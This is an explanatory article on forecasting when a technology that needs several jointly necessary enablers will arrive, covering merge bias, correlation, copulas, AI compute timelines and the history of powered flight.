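# Forecasting technologies whose arrival depends on several other technologies at once

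## What it means for a technology to wait for others

Some technologies cannot work until several others do. One example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software so faithfully that the software behaves as the brain would have. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), this requires a way to scan the brain, a way to interpret the scan and build a model from it, and a computer able to run so large a model. If any one of these is missing, emulation is impossible. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of even the tiny worm *C. elegans*, although researchers have had the complete wiring diagram of its nervous system for nearly four decades, according to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

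People who forecast such a technology usually judge the microscope, the theory and the computer separately, then have to combine those judgments into a single date. Forecasters face the same problem with advanced AI, which depends on chips, electricity, data and better training methods, and the answer matters for decisions that governments and companies are making now.

An *enabler* is a technology or input that another technology needs before it can work. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) gives the transistor and gene splicing as examples. Enablers are *jointly necessary* when the lack of any one prevents the technology from arriving. The intercontinental ballistic missile, another of the Council's cases, combined a rocket motor, a nuclear warhead and a guidance system.

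The *arrival time* of a technology is the date at which it first reaches a stated level of performance, so the date depends on the level chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that the existing methods of preserving and handling brain tissue, an enabler of brain scanning, were good enough for early work on certain small systems but probably not for a detailed scan of a whole brain. A forecast of "brain scanning by 2035" cannot be judged right or wrong unless it states the level.

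A *bottleneck* is the enabler that currently limits the whole, so that improving the others helps little. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that hardware for simulating a mammal's brain now falls short mainly in memory and in the speed at which chips exchange data, and much less in raw processing power. Faster processors alone would therefore help little. But if engineers solve the memory problem, something else will become the limit, so today's bottleneck need not be the enabler that arrives last.

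### All, any, or a trade between them

Enablers can combine in different ways, and the date of the whole depends on which way applies.

A technology that needs several others arrives when the last of them is ready, just as a family leaves for the airport when the last child has shoes on. It doesn't matter how early the other technologies were ready. Each extra requirement can only delay the arrival or leave its date unchanged.

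Sometimes any one of several routes is sufficient, and an extra route can only help. A commuter who can take either the bus or the tram, for example, leaves on whichever comes first. Similarly, brain scanning needs only one approach to become good and cheap enough. One approach cuts the tissue into extremely thin slices and images them with an electron microscope. Another, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until the connections between neurons are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

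Some technologies depend on inputs that can partly replace each other, as insulation and fuel do in heating a house. Thicker insulation reduces the fuel needed over a wide range, but no amount of it will warm a house that has no source of heat. Because many combinations of the two reach the same temperature, the separate arrival dates of the inputs matter less than the date when some sufficient combination becomes affordable.

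Real technologies mix these structures. Brain emulation needs all of its main capabilities, but there is more than one way to achieve the scanning capability. Even the missile allows some substitution, since a larger warhead can make up for worse aim. Forecasters decide how finely to divide a technology into parts and which substitutes to count, and these choices affect the predicted date even before they estimate any probabilities. A forecaster who lists every step on one route and forgets the other routes will tend to predict too late a date.

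### A forecast is a spread of dates

A single year conveys little of what a forecaster believes. A *probability distribution* over dates conveys more, because it gives how likely the technology is to arrive by each year. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives an affordable whole-brain scanner a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. The *median* is 2040, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The *spread* is the width of the distribution, here the 33 years between the 10% and 90% points.

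This distribution is lopsided, with eight years before the median and 25 after it. Technology forecasts are often lopsided this way, because a project can run decades late but cannot finish before today. In such a distribution, the single most likely year usually falls before the median. Readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, often missed the difference between the most likely year and the median. The authors later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

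A distribution can also assign some probability to "never". Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for this with brain emulation, which may be infeasible, however good microscopes get, if no manageable level of detail is enough to model the brain accurately.

When a technology depends on more than one enabler, the forecaster also needs to know how the enablers' arrival dates are related. Suppose it needs a scanner and a theory for reading the scans, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. If the two are independent, the theory will be ready in half of the cases where the scanner is, so the chance of having both by 2040 is 25%.

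Now suppose the same funders pay for both, so that good decades for one tend to be good decades for the other, and both are ready in 40 futures. The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that another event has happened. Given a scanner by 2040, the probability of the theory is now 40 out of 50, or 80%. Without a scanner, it is only 10 out of 50, or 20%. Two uncertain quantities have a positive *correlation* if they tend to be high together and low together. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such tendency, and here it is 0.6 between "scanner ready" and "theory ready".

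Correlation can also be negative. If the two projects compete for a fixed budget, one project's success may make the other's less likely. Both might then be ready in only 15 futures, which is a conditional probability of 30% and a correlation of −0.4.

| Relation between scanner and theory | Chance of each by 2040 | Chance of theory, given scanner | Chance of both by 2040 | Chance of at least one by 2040 |
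|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing for one budget | 50% | 30% | 15% | 85% |
| Unconnected | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Sharing the same funders | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

An expert on scanners and an expert on theory, each asked only about their own field, would give the same forecasts in every row, yet the chance of having both enablers ranges from 15% to 40%. Positive correlation raises that chance, but it makes success by 2040 less likely where either enabler would be enough alone (last column).

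Correlation can come from a *common driver*, such as investment, that speeds or slows several enablers at once. It can also come from *spillover*, where progress in one enabler directly causes progress in another. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that better three-dimensional microscopes and better image-processing software make each other more useful. They also described harmful spillover, in which slow progress in one area can hold back the others by reducing demand for their results and the funding that goes with it.

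### How forecasters usually date a technology

Most methods of technology forecasting were built for a simpler task. *Trend extrapolation* fits a curve to past measurements of a technology's performance and extends it. The best-known example is Moore's law, the long, regular improvement in computer chips. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues began with 5,498 search results on such methods and kept only 25 studies, in part because they required each study to test its curve against data held back from the fitting. Success depends heavily on choosing a suitable curve. The National Research Council warned that it also depends on the causes of the past trend staying in place.

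*Expert surveys* collect judgments where measurements are lacking. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. They then see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. After a few rounds, the organisers report the median. Anonymity keeps a dominant personality from swaying the group.

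A *roadmap* sets out the steps between the present and a chosen goal. Planners can make one by backcasting, which means imagining the finished technology and working backwards through the investments and breakthroughs that would have led to it.

None of these settles when a technology that depends on several others will arrive. Extrapolation needs a series of measurements, and there may be none for a technology that doesn't work until its last part is in place. A rocket motor and a warhead, for example, don't work as a guided missile until a guidance system is added. Forecasters can extrapolate the parts, but some parts have much better data than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power to be among the easiest enablers of brain emulation to project, because a mass market pays for it. They thought specialised work, such as imaging large volumes of tissue and identifying cell types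 automatically, would be the hardest to forecast, because few people do it and there is little outside demand for it. Those are also reasons to expect this work to be slow, so a forecaster who extrapolates only computing power may predict brain emulation too early.

Surveys have the problem shown in the table. A panel can give a sound median for the scanner and another for the theory without anyone asking whether an early scanner would make an early theory more likely. A roadmap shows which parts depend on which, but its arrows have no probabilities unless someone adds them. The National Research Council's committee thought that no single method was fully adequate and recommended combining several. That advice is sensible for jointly necessary enablers, but it doesn't specify how to combine the methods.

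### What advanced AI waits for

Developers make today's AI systems by *training*, which means running a program on a vast number of examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, names compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of progress at the frontier. Electric power is also necessary, because the chips that provide compute can't run without it.

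*Compute* is the computing capacity used to train and run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about two billion years to do that many. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

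*Algorithms* are the methods by which a model learns and works. Better algorithms let a model reach the same capability with less computation, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks this progress separately from hardware. OpenAI's GPT-5 beats its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, though it probably took less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that such efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get *effective compute*, which on these figures has grown ten- to thirtyfold a year. This assumes that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling hardware, which may hold over the range people have observed and fail beyond it.

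*Data* means the text, images and artificially generated examples that a model learns from. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt of *power*, enough for about a million American homes, and that a site of that size takes around two years to build.

Rising spending is a common cause of much of this growth. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold. The periods do not match exactly, but most of the growth in compute evidently comes from higher spending. The same investors also pay for the power supply, much of the data and the researchers who look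 for better algorithms. If revenue fell short of their expectations, several enablers would slow at the same time.

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had by then moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a harder milestone would more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. That milestone is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's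 best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast is therefore a conditional probability, and a reader who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect a later date.

Forecasters disagree about how far the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. Every training run needs electricity, but better algorithms can replace some compute, though it is unclear how much. Forecasters can also take two shortcuts. One is to date advanced AI by the input with the latest median, which tends to give too early a date because any of the other inputs may be delayed. The other is to multiply the inputs' probabilities as if they were independent, even though the same funding drives most of them. This tends to give too late a date when the inputs are all necessary and rise together. It is still unknown which error is larger in actual forecasts, and by how many years dependence between the inputs shifts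 the date.

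## How separate forecasts combine into one date, and what correlation does

A simple case shows how large each of these two errors can be, and the same reasoning carries over to harder cases. Suppose a technology needs n enablers, all of them jointly necessary. Write T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ for their arrival times, and T for the arrival time of the technology itself. If assembling the parts takes no extra time, T is the latest of the separate dates:

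T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The technology has arrived by a given year t only if every enabler has. With P standing for probability,

P(T ≤ t) = P(T₁ ≤ t and T₂ ≤ t and … and Tₙ ≤ t)

If the enablers are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by a given date is the product of their separate chances. Otherwise the forecaster has to use conditional probabilities, multiplying the chance of the first enabler by the chance of the second given the first, the chance of the third given the first two, and so on.

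### Why the last arrival tends to come after the latest forecast

Suppose there are only two possible futures, and they are equally likely. In one, the scanner arrives in 2030 and the theory in 2040. In the other, the dates are swapped. Each enabler arrives in 2035 on average, but a technology that needs both arrives in 2040 in both futures.

In any future, T is at least as late as every enabler's date, so the expected value of T (its probability-weighted average) is at least as late as the latest expected date among the enablers. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points). The average output of a convex function is at least as large as its output for the average inputs. The expected value of T equals the latest expected date only if one particular enabler comes last, or ties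 for last, in every possible future.

*M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) explains the effect with dice. Suppose a task takes as many weeks as a die shows, which is 3.5 on average. If two such tasks run side by side and the next step needs both, the wait is the higher of two throws, about 4.5 weeks on average. With ten tasks, the average wait is about 5.8 weeks, because ten dice show at least one six 84% of the time.

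### Three enablers due in 2035

Suppose a technology needs three enablers, and the forecast for each is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median, here between 2030 and 2040. The curve keeps the arithmetic simple, but it puts about 5% of its probability on dates that have already passed and lacks the long late tail of most technology forecasts.

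If the three technologies are independent, the chance that all have arrived by 2035 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The latest of three independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 0.846 standard deviations above the middle. That is 4.2 years here, so the average date when all three have arrived is about 2039.2.

Correlation changes this. To see how, split each enabler's deviation from 2035 into a part that all three share and a part of its own:

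Tᵢ = 2035 + 5 × (√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two enablers, and S and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part S moves all three dates by the same amount. It can make the technology early or late, but it averages to zero and never separates the last enabler from the others. Only the separate parts do that, and they shrink as ρ grows. For n enablers with the same expected date μ, the same standard deviation σ and equal correlations, the average arrival date is therefore

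E[T] = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

where mₙ is the average of the highest of n independent standard draws: 0.564 for two, 0.846 for three and 1.539 for ten.

With a correlation of 0.5, the 4.2-year delay shrinks to 3.0 years and the average arrival date is 2038.0. The chance of having everything by 2035 doubles to 25%. At this correlation, the shared part S and each separate part Zᵢ have equal weight, so all three enablers arrive by 2035 exactly when −S is larger than every Zᵢ. Because −S and the three Zᵢ are four interchangeable draws, −S is the largest one time in four. With a correlation of 1, all three enablers arrive on the same day, the delay disappears and the chance is 50%.

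| Correlation | Three enablers: chance of all by 2035 | Three enablers: average arrival | Ten enablers: chance of all by 2035 | Ten enablers: average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 2039.2 | 0.1% | 2042.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2038.0 | 9% | 2040.4 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 2037.1 | 20% | 2038.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2035.0 | 50% | 2035.0 |

Because of the square root, a correlation of 0.5 removes only 29% of the average delay, and it takes 0.75 to remove half. Correlation has a much larger effect on the chance of an early arrival. With ten enablers, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 makes the average date a little over two years earlier, but it makes success by 2035 about ninety times as likely, raising the chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11.

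Each additional enabler adds less delay than the one before. If the enablers are independent, three delay the average arrival date by 4.2 years, ten by 7.7 years and a hundred by 12.5 years.

Assuming independence also makes the combined forecast look more precise. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of the arrival date falls from 5 years for one enabler to 3.7 for the last of three and 2.9 for the last of ten, because the lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation for the last of ten is 4.1 years. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore predict too late a date and be too confident in it.

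All of this assumes that the enablers have similar expected dates. If one of the three is expected in 2050 and the other two in 2035, the technology arrives on average only about a month after 2050, even if the three dates are fully independent. If the slow enabler is expected in 2045 instead, the average arrival is less than six months after that. In such cases, the simplest method, forecasting only the slowest enabler, works well.

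The general formula for two enablers shows when this is safe. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the later of two normally distributed quantities with any means, spreads and correlation. The average extra delay beyond the later expected date is

s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

where d is the gap between the two expected dates and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two arrival times. The symbols φ and Φ stand for the height of the standard bell curve at a point and the area under it to the left of that point. When d is several times s, both terms are close to zero. So a gap is large or small only in comparison with the uncertainty. Take an enabler due in 2050, give or take 5 years, and another due in 2035 with a standard deviation of 20 years, perhaps because nobody has yet found a way to build it. The second has a 23% chance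 of coming last, and it adds 2.8 years to the average.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Often nobody knows the correlation. The separate probabilities still set limits on the joint one. If the enablers have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of arriving by some date, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all have arrived) ≤ the smallest p

The upper limit holds because the chance of having every enabler cannot exceed the chance of having the least likely one. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one enabler is missing cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being missing.

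If three enablers each have a 50% chance, their joint chance is between 0% and 50%, a range too wide to be much use. The range is much narrower when each enabler is likely. Three enablers at 90% have a joint chance between 70% and 90%, and assuming independence gives 73%, near the bottom of the range. With ten enablers at 90%, the range widens to between 0% and 90%, and assuming independence gives 35%.

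The median arrival date for the whole technology cannot come before the latest median among its enablers, however strongly the enablers' arrivals are correlated. By that latest date, one enabler still has only a 50% chance of having arrived, so the chance that all of them have arrived is at most 50%.

### Merge bias and the Navy's missile schedule

Engineers faced this problem in the 1950s, when the US Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The programme had perhaps 5,000 events to track, and many could not happen until several lines of work had finished. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the scheduling method later called PERT. For each task, an engineer gave an optimistic time a, a most likely time M and a pessimistic time b. The planners turned these into an expected time, (a + 4M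 + b)/6, and a standard deviation, (b − a)/6. They found the chain of tasks with the longest total expected time, the *critical path*, and used its length as the expected time to completion.

Dating a technology by the enabler with the latest forecast gives a date that is too early when several uncertain paths must all finish. This error is called *merge bias*. The Navy's planners used the same shortcut and knew about the error. They calculated that two parallel tasks, each expected to take 12 months with a standard deviation of one month, would both be finished after about 12.5 months on average, while their method gave 12. Their "very rough guess" was that the shortcut might make the forecast for the whole programme a couple of months too early. They used it anyway, because the exact calculation was too much for the computers they hoped to use, and because managers could use a critical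 path to see which delays mattered most.

Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) presented PERT to other researchers in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. In a passage that Ballesteros-Pérez quotes, they admitted that PERT's expected times were "always too small". Charles Clark, one of the paper's four authors, offered a better calculation in his 1961 formulas, but it went largely unused. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, a history that accompanies their scheduling textbook, report that Clark's paper attracted very little attention for a long time, while the Navy team's shortcuts became standard practice.

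According to Ballesteros-Pérez, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) found in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* that PERT gives too early an average date unless one path is clearly longer than the rest, as in the example of the enabler due in 2050. Klingel (1966), in *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, described an actual project where the bias was very large. The project had several parallel paths of similar expected length, each very uncertain, and PERT led the manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Schonberger (1981), in *Why Projects Are “Always” Late*, was still trying to explain this bias to working project managers, whose methods generally ignored it.

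The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now includes merge bias in its official advice. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a house whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers that to 22%. These figures come from multiplying the separate chances, which assumes the tests are independent. Without that assumption, the limits above allow anything from 20% to 60% for two tests.

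GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter, whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging lines of work. The programme's review in December 2010 had identified a single risk, and nobody had analysed the risk in the schedule as a whole. If each line had a 99% chance of finishing on time and they were independent, the chance of all 57 finishing on time would be 56%. At 95% each, it would be 5%. But lines of work in one shipyard are unlikely to be independent. At 99% each, the chance of all finishing on time could be anywhere between 43% and 99%, depending on how they are related.

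The Navy's report pointed out that two paths with a task in common have correlated lengths, since a delay to that task delays both. Yet the well-known papers that followed mostly assumed independence, and Baker and Trietsch say that the field "simply glossed over" correlation until recently. Banerjee and Paul (2008), in *On path correlation and PERT bias*, studied which way PERT's estimate errs when it ignores correlation. For normal distributions, Slepian's inequality describes how correlation affects the last arrival. If the separate forecasts stay the same and no pair's correlation falls, the chance that everything is ready by any given date cannot fall. Higher correlation therefore makes the average date of the last arrival earlier, or at least no later. This result fails for some other distributions.

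Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, used records of five real projects to test whether task times are independent. For each project, they calculated the probability that independent tasks would have a total time as low as the actual total or lower. If tasks were independent, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many projects. But two of the five were below 1% and one was above 99%, a pattern that would arise by chance only about once in 13,000 tries. Tasks within a project had evidently tended to run fast or slow together, as if one hidden factor had multiplied all their times.

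In a second group, eight of nine projects would have missed a deadline that PERT rated 90% safe, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic. So even a perfect treatment of correlation can't make up for poor separate forecasts. Tasks in one project also share managers and workers, so their durations are more likely to be correlated than the arrival dates of technologies in different fields.

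### Where correlation comes from

Two enablers can be correlated for several reasons, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome.

Investment is a typical common driver. In the three-enabler example, if uncertainty about funding shifts all three dates together with a standard deviation of 3 years, and technical uncertainty specific to each enabler adds a standard deviation of 4 years, each date keeps its original standard deviation of 5 years, because variances (squared standard deviations) add and 9 + 16 = 25. The correlation between any two dates is the shared part of the variance, 9/25 or 0.36. The average arrival date then moves from 2039.2 to 2038.4, so even a common driver this large brings it forward by less than a year.

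Spillover and a common driver can produce the same pattern in past data, but a new policy has different effects in each case. If progress on the scanner spills over into the theory, a donor who pays for a faster scanner will also speed up the theory. If the two have moved together only because the same agencies fund both, the donor's money will not speed up the theory. Spillover can also run in only one direction, which a single correlation figure does not show.

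A shared shock is one event that affects several enablers at once, such as a war that closes factories. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that would delay all three enablers by ten years. An expert on each enabler would correctly include that 10% in their own forecast. A forecaster who then treats the three forecasts as independent counts the war as three separate risks, and gets a 27% chance that at least one enabler suffers such a delay. The correct figure is still 10%, because the same war would delay all three.

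When enablers compete for one budget or the same few specialists, their arrival dates become negatively correlated. In an extreme version of the example, each year by which one enabler arrives earlier delays the other two by a combined year, and the correlation between each pair is −0.5. All three can then never arrive before 2035, and the average date by which they have all arrived is 2040.2, a year later than under independence. GAO considers negative correlation less common than positive correlation in programme management, but gives no figures.

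GAO also warns that data on correlation often do not exist, so analysts use judgment, and correlations chosen pair by pair may be inconsistent with one another. It suggests listing the risks instead. The analyst records which tasks each risk would affect, then runs a simulation in which a risk that occurs affects all of those tasks. The shared risks make the tasks correlated, so the analyst doesn't have to guess coefficients.

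If work on the theory cannot begin until the scanner is finished, their durations add up. Correlation does not change the average of a sum, but it widens the spread because long durations tend to occur together. In GAO's simulated house-building schedule, setting a 90% correlation between related trades moved the median finish only from 25 to 24 February, but moved the date with an 80% chance of being met from 4 to 9 March. Correlation makes the average finish earlier only where parallel paths meet, and most real projects have both parallel paths and long sequences.

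### Joining the forecasts with a copula

The bell-curve formulas don't apply when experts give lopsided forecasts of different shapes. A *copula* is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence, without changing the originals.

To simulate one possible future, a computer draws a percentile for each enabler, using the copula to make the draws tend to be high together or low together. It then looks up the date at the drawn percentile in each enabler's forecast. In the previous section's invented scanner forecast, for example, a draw at the 90th percentile means 2065. The technology arrives in the simulated future on the latest of these dates. After thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution of arrival dates for the technology.

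Baker and Trietsch (2024) caution in *Research Notes for Chapter 19* that simulation correctly measures the gap between the latest forecast and the true average only if the separate distributions are sound and the correlations are included.

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its percentiles from correlated bell curves. Its weakness is that the link between two dates weakens towards zero as the dates become more extreme, unless the correlation is exactly 1. With a correlation of 0.5, when one enabler arrives among its earliest 5% of dates, the other arrives among its own earliest 5% about 24% of the time. The figure falls to 13% for the earliest 1% and 5% for the earliest 0.1%.

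Real enablers may behave differently, because a sudden surge in funding or a discovery that helps every field could make all of them extremely early at once. A copula based on Student's t distribution keeps some of the link between extremely early arrivals. With the same correlation and a common setting (four degrees of freedom), if one enabler arrives in the earliest 1% of its range, the other has about a 28% chance of doing the same. That chance levels off near 25% for still more extreme dates. If the scanner and the theory each have a 1% chance of arriving by 2028, the Gaussian copula gives a 0.13% chance of having both by then, and the t copula gives about twice that.

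When every enabler is necessary, a Gaussian copula can understate the chance that the whole technology comes surprisingly early. It can also overstate the chance that it comes very late, though by less. One very late enabler is enough to delay the whole technology, so if the very late dates tend to coincide, fewer possible futures contain a very late enabler. Extreme cases are rare, so the record of past technologies seldom shows which copula is right.

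### Capacity limits and alternative routes

Sometimes a forecaster fixes the date and asks how much will be possible by then. If the project needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the answer is the minimum of the amounts that each input will support. Suppose that by 2035 each of three inputs will support 100 units of output on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If they are independent, the scarcest will support only about 83 units on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the average is 88, and with a correlation of 1 it is 100. Positive correlation therefore raises the expected capacity for the same reason that it brings forward the date when everything is ready. Epoch AI used a copula to combine limits of this kind in its study of AI training by 2030.

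Correlation has the opposite effect when there are alternative routes and the earliest success sets the date. The Navy Special Projects Office had foreseen the case of alternative routes. If teams pursue them in parallel and drop the others as soon as one succeeds, the planner should use the shortest time instead of the longest.

Suppose the three technologies due in 2035 are rival ways of scanning a brain. If they are independent, the first will arrive around 2030.8 on average, and there is an 87.5% chance of having at least one by 2035. With a correlation of 0.5, these figures become 2032.0 and 75%. With a correlation of 1, they become 2035 and 50%, and the extra routes add nothing because all three succeed or fail together. A research funder who wants to guard against failure should therefore back approaches that would fail for different reasons.

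Suppose a technology needs both a theory and a scanner, each with the same forecast as before and independent of the other. The average arrival date is 2037.8. A second, independent way to build the scanner brings it forward to 2036.4, halving the delay. Correlation between the two ways of building the scanner would reduce that benefit, while correlation between the theory and the scanners would bring the date forward. A single correlation figure can't show both effects, so the forecaster has to know which enablers are substitutes before deciding whether the forecast is biased early or late.

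### Two errors in opposite directions

In the example of three necessary enablers, suppose the true correlation is 0.5, which makes the average arrival date 2038.0. A forecaster who ignores the joint requirement and takes the latest single date will predict 2035, which is 3.0 years too early. One who accounts for the requirement but assumes independence will predict 2039.2, which is 1.2 years too late. With ten enablers, the first error grows to 5.4 years and the second to 2.3. In this simple model, the two errors are equal at a correlation of 0.75, whatever the number of enablers, and ignoring the joint requirement is the larger error only below that correlation.

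The comparison changes for the chance that the technology arrives early. For ten enablers with a correlation of 0.5, the true chance of having all of them by 2035 is 9%. Using the latest single forecast gives 50%, more than five times too high. Assuming independence gives 0.1%, about ninety times too low, which could lead a government to dismiss a possibility it should prepare for. If the enablers compete with each other and their correlation is negative, both methods predict too early a date.

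## How enablers came together in powered flight, deep learning and mRNA vaccines

In the formulas above, we assumed that a technology arrives as soon as its last enabler does, and we took the correlation between enablers as given. The histories of powered flight, deep learning and mRNA vaccines provide some evidence on both points. In each case, we can say roughly when each enabler became good enough, which came last, and what a forecaster could have seen ten years earlier. The dates are judgments, because "good enough" depends on the design that finally worked.

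### Powered flight

An aeroplane needs wings to lift it, an engine and propellers to push it forward, and a way for the pilot to balance and steer it. Orville and Wilbur Wright were the first to combine all three, on 17 December 1903.

Usable wings came first. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published measurements of curved wings in 1889 and made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights' early gliders produced less lift than the brothers had calculated, so in late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They used the results to design efficient wings for their 1902 glider.

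The best engine belonged to a rival, Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. He flew an unmanned, engine-powered model in May 1896, according to *Flying* magazine. A Monash University timeline shows that he obtained $50,000 from the War Department in 1898 to build a version that could carry a person by 1899. AviationPros' *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History* reports that he first planned to use two 12-horsepower engines. But the engine that Stephen Balzer built for him in 1899 produced about 8 horsepower and ran for only a few minutes at a time, according to Google Arts & Culture. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, then redesigned it. Its output reached some 18 horsepower by March 1901 and 52 by March 1903, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*.

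Control was the enabler that most of the Wrights' rivals neglected. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which works only for a small, light glider. The Wrights twisted the wings to raise one side or the other, and in October 1902 they linked this mechanism to a movable rudder, which let them turn the glider and recover their balance reliably. They looked for an engine only after that. No manufacturer offered one that suited them, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks.

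| | Langley's Aerodrome | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | 120 pounds | about 180 pounds |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 2.3 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Attempts in late 1903 | Two, both ending in the Potomac River | Four flights on 17 December, the longest 59 seconds |

Manly's figure of 120 pounds was for "the engine proper", without extras such as cooling water. Even if the extras had doubled the weight, Langley's engine would still have produced more than three times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. Google Arts & Culture calls the power-to-weight ratio of Langley's engine the best in the world until 1906.

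Langley's aircraft failed on 7 October and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The National Air and Space Museum's *Langley Aerodrome A* attributes the failures to his decision to enlarge the unmanned model, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls didn't suit a full-sized aircraft. In October the aircraft also caught on its launching mechanism, which could instead explain that failure.

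A later experiment supports the museum's view. In 1914, the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss restored the Aerodrome and got it off the water for a few brief hops. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* reports that the old engine then produced only two-thirds of its 1903 power, but that Curtiss had replaced Langley's flimsy hollow ribs with solid laminated wood. Curtiss had also changed the propellers, ignition and launch method, so the stiffer wings may not be the only reason the machine did better with a weaker engine.

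Which enabler came last depends on whether we consider what anyone had built or only what the Wrights had. In March 1901, Manly's engine was already more powerful than the one the Wrights later flew with, and it was probably light enough. So for the world as a whole, control came last, in October 1902. But the Wrights didn't have Manly's engine, so for them the engine came last.

This complicates the rule that a technology arrives with its last enabler. The technology can arrive only once a single team has all the enablers, which may be later than when they all exist somewhere, and here was 14 months later. According to the Monash University timeline, the glider builder Augustus Herring left the Wrights' camp in October 1902 and told Langley of their success, so lack of news doesn't fully explain the delay.

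A forecaster in 1893 could have read Lilienthal's book and collected figures on engines, which were improving quickly. There were no comparable figures for control, and few people saw it as the main problem. Even Wilbur Wright, by his own later account, told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

### Can one measurable enabler date the whole?

Engines were the easiest enabler to measure, and they may have been enough to forecast powered flight. In his January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a forecaster could have dated flight from engines' power-to-weight ratio alone. He reasoned that once this ratio matched that of bird muscles, people should have expected a flying machine within a few years, even if nobody yet understood how birds steer or soar.

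Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on historical engines and plotted it against bird muscle. The engines improved over time and matched bird muscle at about the time of the first flights, and the Wrights' engine was close to that level. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

The argument depends on power making up for a lack of ingenuity. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, an inventor could fly with a crude and wasteful design, so someone would eventually have succeeded without the Wrights' insights. Kokotajlo argued that more power makes a working design easier to find, but he noted that some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would fail even with such an engine.

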